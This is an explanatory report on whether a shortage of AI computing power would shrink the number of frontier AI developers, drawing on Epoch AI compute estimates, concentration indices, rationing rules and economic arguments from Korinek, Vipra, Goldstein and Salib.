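# Whether a shortage of computing power would leave fewer frontier AI developers

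## Compute, scarcity and the developers at the frontier

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations and installed in data centres by the hundred thousand. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. The most capable models need enormous numbers of these chips, and since 2022 demand has often exceeded supply. This has raised the worry that if suppliers have to ration chips and data-centre capacity, smaller laboratories may drop out and leave the most advanced AI to a few well-supplied firms and states. Some people would welcome that, because a few developers might agree on safety more easily than many. Others expect those few to entrench themselves and escape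 control.

Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips, calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on theoretical peak speeds, and two fleets with the same rating can do different amounts of real work.

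### Three jobs for the same chips

A developer needs accelerators for three jobs. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over huge amounts of data. Research consists largely of smaller experiments, which staff use to decide what is worth training at full size. Serving customers, or inference, means running the finished model each time someone gives it a question or task. All three jobs draw on the same stock of accelerators, so a developer that runs short has to choose between them.

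Developers divide their compute differently between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (which includes training) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The research share was higher in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic used a larger share for research in the first half of 2026. Its compute bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, and according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of that went to serving customers.

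A successful product can therefore leave its developer short of computing power. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. Moonshot was also about to make Kimi K3 an open-weight model by publishing its weights, or trained parameters, so that other organisations could download it and run it on their own chips. Developers that keep their weights private cannot shift demand to other organisations' chips this way.

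Developers cannot always move chips from one job to another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud platforms and share the proceeds. Epoch AI pointed out in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that a developer may not control those machines and so may be unable to use them for research.

### From chip designer to AI developer

Nvidia designs chips but has them made by a foundry, a factory that manufactures other companies' designs. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has "almost a monopoly", according to the data-analytics professor Daswin De Silva in Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins the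 processor and memory into one unit. By June 2026 memory and packaging had also become bottlenecks, and eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) linked them to tighter access to GPUs and changes in cloud prices.

Cloud companies come next in the chain. They buy accelerators, install them in data centres and rent them out. The largest, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. They order Nvidia's chips years ahead, according to Axios. Newer firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers are last in the chain. A developer that signs a "partnership" with a cloud company is usually buying reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage rather than buildings.

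A shortage at any link in the supply chain eventually reaches the developer, but a different supplier at each link decides who goes without. TSMC divides its production lines among chip designers, Nvidia divides its chips among cloud companies, and a cloud company divides its data centres among its tenants and its own AI teams. The term "rationing rule" means whatever determines who gets supplied: price, the supplier's preference, an earlier contract, ownership, or a government order.

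### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In principle, Epoch AI counts both the developers with the most compute and those with less that still compete on capability, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. The developers with the most compute only partly overlap with those that compete on capability.

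Anthropic led in capability in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models trailed closed ones. On December 3, 93 days had passed since a publicly available closed model first reached Kimi's score, and 177 since one first reached Ergo's, though private models may have reached those scores earlier. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meta are also close behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had just overtaken their models when Franzen (2026) wrote *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

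A model's measured distance from the frontier depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the benchmarks in its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one rose from 3 points to 12. Any count of frontier developers therefore depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still be included.

On compute, Epoch AI puts five American developers first, and they get their chips in quite different ways:

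| Developer | Owned or rented | Main sources of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rented | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX; now also leasing data centres of its own |
| OpenAI | Rented | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; newer contracts with Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | Owned by parent | Part of Google's fleet; Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Both | Part of Meta's fleet; contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius |
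| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Owned by parent | SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee |

A laboratory owned by a large technology company gets only part of its parent's computing power. Google rents much of its compute to outside customers, and Meta needs a large part of its own for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that Google's and Meta's laboratories each had roughly half of their parent's working chips at the end of 2025, with wide margins of error. Amazon, which trains Ergo, is one of the largest owners of accelerators, but it is unclear how many it sets aside for its own models. Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for Moonshot, DeepSeek or the other Chinese developers, which also have to work around American export controls on chips.

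### Two kinds of scarcity

Compute can become scarce because supply falls. A war over Taiwan or a severe enough earthquake could stop TSMC's factories, and an embargo could keep finished chips from reaching some buyers. Compute can also become scarce while supply is growing fast, if demand grows faster.

Computing power is short in 2026 even though the supply is growing quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. But demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Sevilla (2026) in *Is a compute crunch coming?*. The price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30% by May.

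Producers cannot close such a gap quickly. Huxiu's Chinese analysis *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026) explains that electric power for data centres was the main limit in 2024 and 2025, but chips became the tightest limit in 2026. Demand for TSMC's most advanced production was about three times its capacity, and customers had booked its newest lines through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years or longer. Memory supply is also hard to expand, since a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

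The two kinds of shortage would probably affect developers differently. When supply grows but demand grows faster, a small laboratory can have more chips than a year ago and still hold a smaller share of the world's total. If its stock doubles while the world's triples, its share falls by a third. It can still buy more at some price. If new production stopped, installed chips would keep working and their holders would keep them. Newcomers might be unable to buy chips at any price, and governments might well step in to allocate what was left.

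World computing capacity has kept growing throughout the boom, so recent evidence mainly concerns shortages in which demand outgrows supply. The closest case to a fall in supply is the American export controls, which cut off one group of buyers while total supply kept rising. Lessons from 2026 may therefore apply poorly to a blockade of Taiwan, which could reduce total supply.

### Three meanings of consolidation

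Consolidation in AI can mean three things. The number of independent frontier developers can fall, because some merge, give up, or drop too far behind to count. A few companies can come to hold a larger share of compute; Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Or a developer can stay formally independent, with its own owners, staff and models, but depend on a rival's chips, which is harder to see from outside.

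Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that buys compute from its competitors. It told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its plans from the capacity it orders. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Another supplier, SpaceX, owns a competing laboratory. According to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026, *Anthropic, Amended*), Anthropic has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before the replacement capacity is due to arrive.

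How much this dependence matters is debatable. Anthropic has spent years developing software that moves its work between four makes of chip and several clouds, so no single supplier can easily shut it down. A supplier that has invested in Anthropic and earns billions from it would also lose money by cutting it off. Anthropic is also trying to become less dependent by leasing data centres that partners will build and run for it. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, a commitment few smaller developers could make.

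A single deal can fit some of the three meanings but not others. In 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of frontier developers and the ownership of the chips did not change. But Anthropic had the use of more compute, SpaceX's own laboratory had less, and Anthropic now relied on another developer's parent company.

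Economists usually put a number on the second meaning with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, called the concentration index from here on. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with a quarter of the market each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the shares become 50, 25 and 25, and the index rises to 2,500 + 625 + 625 = 3,750. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to 0. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 5,200, more than twice the score of four equal firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.9 for an index of 5,200.

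The result depends on whether the index uses shares of chips owned or shares of chips used. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so they are nearly absent from an index of owners but among the largest in an index of users. An index of users also misses developers' dependence on a shared supplier. If four equal developers all rent from one cloud company, the index of users is 2,500, the same as if each had its own data centres, while the index of owners is 10,000.

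### Whether the field would shrink, and whether that would be good

The debate over scarce compute concerns whether a shortage would shrink the field of frontier developers, in any of the three senses, and whether a smaller field would be better for safety and for the public. People often argue as if answering the first question also answered the second.

How frontier developers would behave after a shortage depends on much more than how many remain. If three remained and were evenly matched, each might fear that pausing for safety tests would give the other two the lead. If one were far ahead, it could slow down without losing its lead, but it could also ignore everybody else. If all three rented from the same cloud company, that company could enforce a safety agreement by withholding chips from any developer that broke it, or use the same threat to favour its own models. Knowing one another's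 plans and having few parties to watch might help three firms reach an agreement, but would also help them keep out a fourth or resist a regulator together.

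## Economic reasoning: how a shortage could shrink the field, and why it might not

Whether a shortage drives developers out depends largely on how the available chips are rationed. The main methods are price, the supplier's choice, earlier contracts, ownership and government order, and each favours a different kind of developer.

### Whom each rationing rule favours

If chips are rationed by price, they go to the highest bidder. This helps developers with rich backers, or with products that earn a lot from each chip, and a newcomer can have either. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three of a popular leaderboard. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) interpreted this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier. Rationing by price is hardest on developers with little revenue, such as university groups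 and laboratories that give their models away. Developers that own their chips or have fixed-price contracts are hardly affected, because they pay the higher price only for additional computing power.

A supplier may instead hold its price down and choose its customers. It will often prefer large customers that order years ahead, but it can have reasons to help a small one. Nvidia gave CoreWeave, then a newcomer, preferential access to its chips to make the cloud market more competitive, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the same work.

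Existing contracts favour developers that ordered early and in bulk. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and Vipra and Korinek noted that such deals help smooth over shortages. A laboratory that starts up after the queue has formed gets no such help, however good its research. But a developer whose contract expires during a shortage may have to go to the back of the queue.

A cloud company can meet its own needs for computing power before its customers' needs. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have been "over 40" per cent if Azure had received all the GPUs delivered in the previous two quarters, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Much of that capacity went to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research. Hood advised analysts to read the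 Azure forecast as a guide to how much capacity Microsoft would allocate to Azure, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. So a laboratory inside a cloud company may get chips that outside customers can't, but it has to compete for them with the company's other products, such as office software.

Governments could override all of this by giving priority to the armed forces, a national champion or public researchers. The United States already restricts which countries may buy its best chips. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends continuing to limit China's access while encouraging other countries to buy American. Government allocation would probably also reward lobbying. Vipra and Korinek warned that large AI companies may press for regulation that makes entry harder, and these companies would also have a strong reason to lobby for a quota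 of chips.

Several of these rules can apply to the same chip on its way to a developer. For example, Nvidia might favour a small cloud company, which then sells all its computing capacity to the highest bidder.

### A worked example

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Developers A, B, C and D hold 30, 25, 20 and 15, and many small users share the other 10. Then supply falls to 60.

There are two plausible tests of who is still at the frontier. A developer passes the absolute test if it has at least 15 units, assuming a frontier model takes that much to build. It passes the relative test if it has at least half as much as the leader. All four developers pass both tests before the shortage.

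| | A | B | C | D | Others | Pass the absolute test | Pass the relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone takes the same percentage cut | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Largest contracts first | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C owns its chips, the rest take equal percentage cuts | 15 | 12.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Proportional cuts push C and D below the fixed minimum but leave everyone's share the same. The concentration index stays at 2,150 (counting the small users as negligible), so a regulator watching market shares would see no change. If suppliers honour the largest contracts first, A and B lose nothing, C keeps a quarter of its computing power and D gets none. The index then doubles to about 4,300.

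The last row shows that a shortage can also change who leads. C moves from third to first because it owns its chips and keeps all 20 units, while the other developers lose half of theirs.

So the effect of a shortage on the number of frontier developers depends on how computing power is rationed and whether the frontier is an absolute or a relative standard. A model may need a certain amount of training before it can do something useful at all, which suggests an absolute standard. But customers compare models, and in fields such as trading or litigation a slightly better model can win most of the business, which suggests a relative one.

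The results of the two tests can also reverse if supply grows, as it has in 2026. Suppose it doubles to 200 and the two largest developers split all of the new compute. They now hold 80 and 75, while C and D still have 20 and 15. All four pass the absolute test, but only the two largest pass the relative one.

### Fixed costs and the number of developers

The fixed minimum in the example is a simplified version of the cost of training. A developer pays this cost before it has any customers, and the amount is the same whether it later serves a thousand people or a billion. A developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer, so it can charge less.

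Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market would tend toward concentration. Training a model is expensive but each answer from it is cheap, which gives large sellers an advantage. One model can also do many jobs, from planning holidays to checking code, so a developer can enter a new line of business without paying for training again. The first firms into the market also secure scarce compute, data and experienced staff, and later ones may have to pay more for them or go without. Vipra and Korinek expected a few dominant firms at the frontier and plenty of competition behind it, where older chips are good enough and more engineers know how to build the models.

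Fixed costs limit how many developers can stay at the frontier. Let F be the fixed yearly cost of staying there, and M the total that customers pay all developers each year beyond the cost of serving them. If the developers share M equally, at most M/F of them can break even. With M at $40 billion and F at $10 billion, at most four can. If F triples to $30 billion and M only doubles to $80 billion, at most two can.

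Korinek and Vipra argued in the 2024 version of their paper that the number of firms a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast", because spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. But the market was growing too, and they thought it unclear whether spending or the market would grow faster.

A shortage affects both M and F. Higher chip prices raise F for any developer that has to buy at the current price. The shortage also limits how much AI anyone can sell, which may push up the price of AI services and so raise M. Developers with cheap chips from an old contract get the higher revenue without the higher cost, while a newcomer has to pay the higher cost to get that revenue.

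Vipra and Korinek forecast a concentrated frontier in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, but the forecast did badly at first. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. The original GPT-4 was a fixed standard and an old one by then, but the leaders were also close to each other. OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked laboratory's on a given request. Prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Korinek and Vipra were still concerned about concentration but described the market at the time as fiercely competitive.

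### When the cloud company is also a rival

Foreclosure means a supplier denies its rivals something they need, or supplies it on worse terms. A cloud company with its own AI models could do this to a developer that rents its chips. Korinek and Vipra wrote, for example, that Microsoft could use its position "to strangle OpenAI". Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was starting to develop competing models. OpenAI has since signed up several other suppliers.

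Foreclosure is normally a poor strategy, because the cloud company loses the rent and the developer it turned away goes to another cloud. A shortage makes foreclosure more effective, because the developer may find every other cloud full, and cheaper, because the cloud company can rent the same chips to somebody else straight away. Foreclosure is also harder to prove in a shortage, because every supplier has to turn some customers down and can always say it had no room.

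A supplier may still hold back if it owns part of the developer or if the developer can easily move to other chips. Both are true of Anthropic and its main suppliers. A supplier may also want a reputation for reliability, since future large tenants will ask how it treated earlier ones.

Joint ownership of chips and models also has benefits, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge. If two separate firms each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. A developer that has tuned its software to one supplier's chips also risks a sudden price rise, which it wouldn't face if the two were one company. These savings can make AI cheaper for customers while making it harder for independent laboratories to compete.

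### How an advantage could outlast the shortage

Developers that lost out in a shortage could buy more chips once they became plentiful again, but by then they might be too far behind to catch up. A developer with enough compute during the shortage trains a better model, earns more from it and uses the money to buy more compute. It can also sign contracts for chips before they are made, so part of the new supply is already sold when it arrives.

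Recruitment reinforces this loop. Researchers like to work where they can run large experiments, and companies use access to compute to recruit them, according to Korinek and Vipra. It takes years to train a replacement. The models may also reinforce the loop, because a laboratory with a better private model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could, at the extreme, end in a monopoly. This depends on further progress not becoming harder too quickly.

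The loop weakens if competition keeps prices close to the cost of serving customers, because a better model then brings in little money to spend on chips. Investors can also pay for a challenger's compute before it has any revenue, as they did for xAI. The loop is therefore most dangerous when the leader can charge well above cost, which a shortage might allow by leaving rivals unable to take on more customers.

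### Cheaper training and fast followers

The most direct challenge to this reasoning is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an essay by the legal and philosophical scholars Goldstein and Salib in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online journal. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. High fixed costs can create one, but Goldstein and Salib point out that this depends on how large those costs are relative to the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those numbers, fixed costs don't keep competitors out.

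This comparison probably understates the cost of staying at the frontier because it counts only the final training run and leaves out experiments. Anthropic's compute for research and training cost roughly $6 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue has also risen quickly, so the ratio may still be manageable for the largest developers, though it would not be for a small one.

Goldstein and Salib have a better argument, based on what they call fast-following. Matching the best model on the day of its release is enormously expensive, but matching it some months later is cheap. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train in late 2024 and easily beat GPT-4, which had cost about $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that other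 developers can now repeat what DeepSeek did for about the same price.

They give two reasons why followers can keep doing this. The first is that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. The second is that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. In the worked example, if doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute, C's 5 units would still give it about 84% of the performance that A gets from 30. The relative test, which requires half the leader's compute, would then be much too strict.

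Whether that is reassuring depends on what the missing 16% contains. Developers measure performance by things like how well a model predicts text, and a small improvement there can bring a sudden gain in what the model can do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect that only the largest investors will be able to use such a new ability at first. Those investors may face little or no competition until others catch up.

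Another of Goldstein and Salib's points applies especially well to a shortage. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to meet the remaining demand more cheaply than the first. Similarly, a developer with the best model can't take the whole market if it lacks the chips to serve more users. Customers it can't serve will go to the second-best model or the third. Scarcity could therefore keep weaker developers in business, provided that they have chips themselves.

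The essay also argues that AI has weaker network effects than social media, because a chatbot, unlike Facebook, doesn't become more useful to someone when their friends join. Data from users has become less important now that models learn largely by attempting problems with checkable answers. Customers have different tastes in models, which leaves room for more than one. The essay even argues that some market power is useful, because the hope of temporary profits encourages developers to innovate.

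However, Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They call those markets substantially more concentrated than the market for models and acknowledge that the omission excludes arguments about companies that operate in both. Their essay is therefore a good answer to the claim that training costs alone will produce a monopoly, but it is much less useful for understanding a cloud company that has too few chips and its own model to sell.

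### Wider access and better leading models

Efficiency gains lower the cost of entry, but they help the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues separate these effects with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of compute b = f_h(i). That compute produces a model with performance p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips and better algorithms both let a developer reach a given performance for less money. This is the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements also let a developer get better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. The largest investors therefore stay ahead while everybody else reaches what used to be the frontier.

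If the computing power required halves every eight months, the absolute minimum in the worked example would fall from 15 units to 7.5 after the first eight months. All four developers would then be above it if their supplies had been cut proportionally. If suppliers had filled the largest contracts first, C's 5 units would be enough after about 13 months, but D would still have nothing to train with. In either case, reaching the minimum would only bring a developer to the old standard, which A would have passed by then.

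The gap between leading developers and the rest can close if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives much of an advantage on that task. Pilz and colleagues note that even then, leaders may keep their customers by building AI into products that people already use.

The model initially assumes that every developer's investment stays constant and that all developers benefit equally from new methods. Relaxing these assumptions mostly favours the leaders, because large developers have increased their spending faster than others, publish much less about their algorithms than before, and in some cases design their own chips. A shortage also hurts small developers, because the price of compute may stop falling or even rise, as it did in 2026. They then have to rely on better algorithms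 alone, and many of the best ones are secret.

### Learning from rivals, and suppliers who want more customers

A small developer can save compute by training its model on a better model's answers. Stanford researchers tried this in 2023 with Alpaca, a small model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Vipra and Korinek reported later research which found that such models imitated larger ones well on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth. That finding is old and concerns small models. The best open-weight model lags the leading models by about three months, so followers can stay close, but the lag doesn't show how much of this comes from training on rivals' outputs. A developer that relies on this method also needs others to keep training better models, and it still needs its own chips.

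Suppliers have their own reasons for keeping many companies in the field. A chip designer with only three or four customers has little bargaining power, and is worse off if those customers start making their own chips, as Google and Amazon have. CNAS found that companies throughout the industry worry about depending on too few suppliers and too few customers. Nvidia's help for CoreWeave fits that concern well.

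Yet having more cloud companies doesn't guarantee more developers. Microsoft soon signed a deal with CoreWeave to get Nvidia's newest chips for OpenAI, and Vipra and Korinek concluded that Nvidia's policy had only shifted the incentive for integration further up the supply chain. Nvidia wanted more buyers for its chips, but it had no particular reason to care how many laboratories those buyers served.

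### More developers, but the same few suppliers

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, found evidence for both sides. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers on what the brief calls the AI Economic Frontier, those offering the best performance available at some price, rose from 2 to 8 in the three years to 2026. A model usually stayed on that frontier for only a few months.

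These figures count against the idea that high fixed costs quickly lead to monopoly. They are less informative about the most capable models, because a cheap model of modest ability can be on the OECD's frontier if nothing better is available at its price. Most of the 47 developers may be far behind the best. Falling prices also don't rule out later consolidation. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors dominated the market.

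The OECD sees most of the danger further up the supply chain, in chips and cloud services, where a few firms dominate and some also sell AI models. It expects energy shocks and supply disruptions to favour companies that own their infrastructure, because they can cope with rising costs and tighter finance better than smaller rivals can. This is a judgement about risk, which the brief does not measure.

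## Who holds AI compute, and how the shares are moving

AI developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity capacity, cloud bills and the size of data centres. Epoch AI published such estimates in September 2026 for the five American developers with the most computing power. It runs each calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

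### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

OpenAI is the easiest developer to measure because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has to guess which chips OpenAI has in order to convert power into computing capacity. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but performs 2.5 times as many operations, so a megawatt of GB200s matches about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales, with a delay for installation. This gives an estimate equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

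The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely. If they also cover cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI had just over a million H100-equivalents.

Cloud spending provides a check. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760)

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this method gives 1.64 million, close to the figure from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI had only spending data for Anthropic at the end of 2024. Spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, at $1.95 an hour, comes to about 209,000.

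Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put that capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened its range because OpenAI may have been biased. About half of Anthropic's power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per megawatt than its other chips. Adjusted for this, the estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The memo is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, which was 42% of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's power in the memo was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or much of the capacity may have arrived late in the year. A total above one million is still plausible, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

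For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the parent company. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, and DeepMind may have had 46% of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

The last factor is largely guesswork and could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. The estimate for Meta's laboratory has the same problem. SpaceXAI's range is narrower because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it has in Memphis.

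| Developer | End of 2024 (median) | End of 2025 (median) | End of 2025 (90% range) | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
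| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 3.1× |

Epoch AI originally estimated SpaceXAI's figure at 615,000, and its current documentation lists 635,000. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI, since their ranges overlap almost entirely. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, though the comparison is slightly uneven. Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. OpenAI's total probably excludes the equivalent chips, which could increase it by up to about 25%.

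### Less than half of the world's compute

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of those were running. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two. It concluded that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute.

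Based on the September medians, the five's share is 38% with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one. A longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, because those start from the chips their parent companies have bought. So "less than half" still looks right, but only narrowly if installation is slow. Smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, video, biology and robotics probably use much of the rest.

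The five's combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Assuming the one-quarter delay in both years, that would have raised their share from about 27% to 38%. Compute did not become more concentrated within the group. If the five were the whole market, the concentration index would have been about 2,200 in both years, between the values for four and five equal firms. The 2024 estimates are too rough for small changes to mean much, but the main shift in share seems to have been from everyone else to the five.

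Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use, and it has become more concentrated over time. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers' share rose from 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It attributes about a quarter of the world's compute to Google alone, but DeepMind used only about a tenth of what was running.

The estimates of use stop at the end of 2025, but developers have expanded quickly since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, which is consistent with the half-year total in its share filing. SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own laboratory in mid-2026 after renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It then agreed to rent about 280,000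 more to Google from October. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

### A projection for OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI's May article includes a deliberately naive projection. OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is:

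s(t) = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

This comes to 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would pass 100% after about 5.6 years, so the trend cannot continue beyond then.

The trend would probably break sooner, because the two firms would need an ever larger part of each year's new chips. Each year the world's stock triples, adding twice its starting size, while the two firms' stock quadruples, adding three times its starting size. The firms would therefore need 30% of the new chips in the first year and 95% in the fifth. In the sixth they would need 126%, which they could get only by taking over chips that others were already using. Everyone else's compute would still grow about 48-fold over the first five years, but by only 28% in the fifth year.

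The projection is also very sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI's data now show world compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year rather than tripling. Epoch AI also found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI may slow down too. Its internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, and its compute perhaps 3.3-fold once better chips are included. Applying that rate to both firms changes the result a great deal:

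| Yearly growth of the two firms | Yearly growth of the world | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% |
| 4× | 2.6× | 59% | Reaches 100% after 3.7 years |
| 3.3× | 3× | 25% | 32% |
| 3.3× | 2.6× | 36% | 66% |
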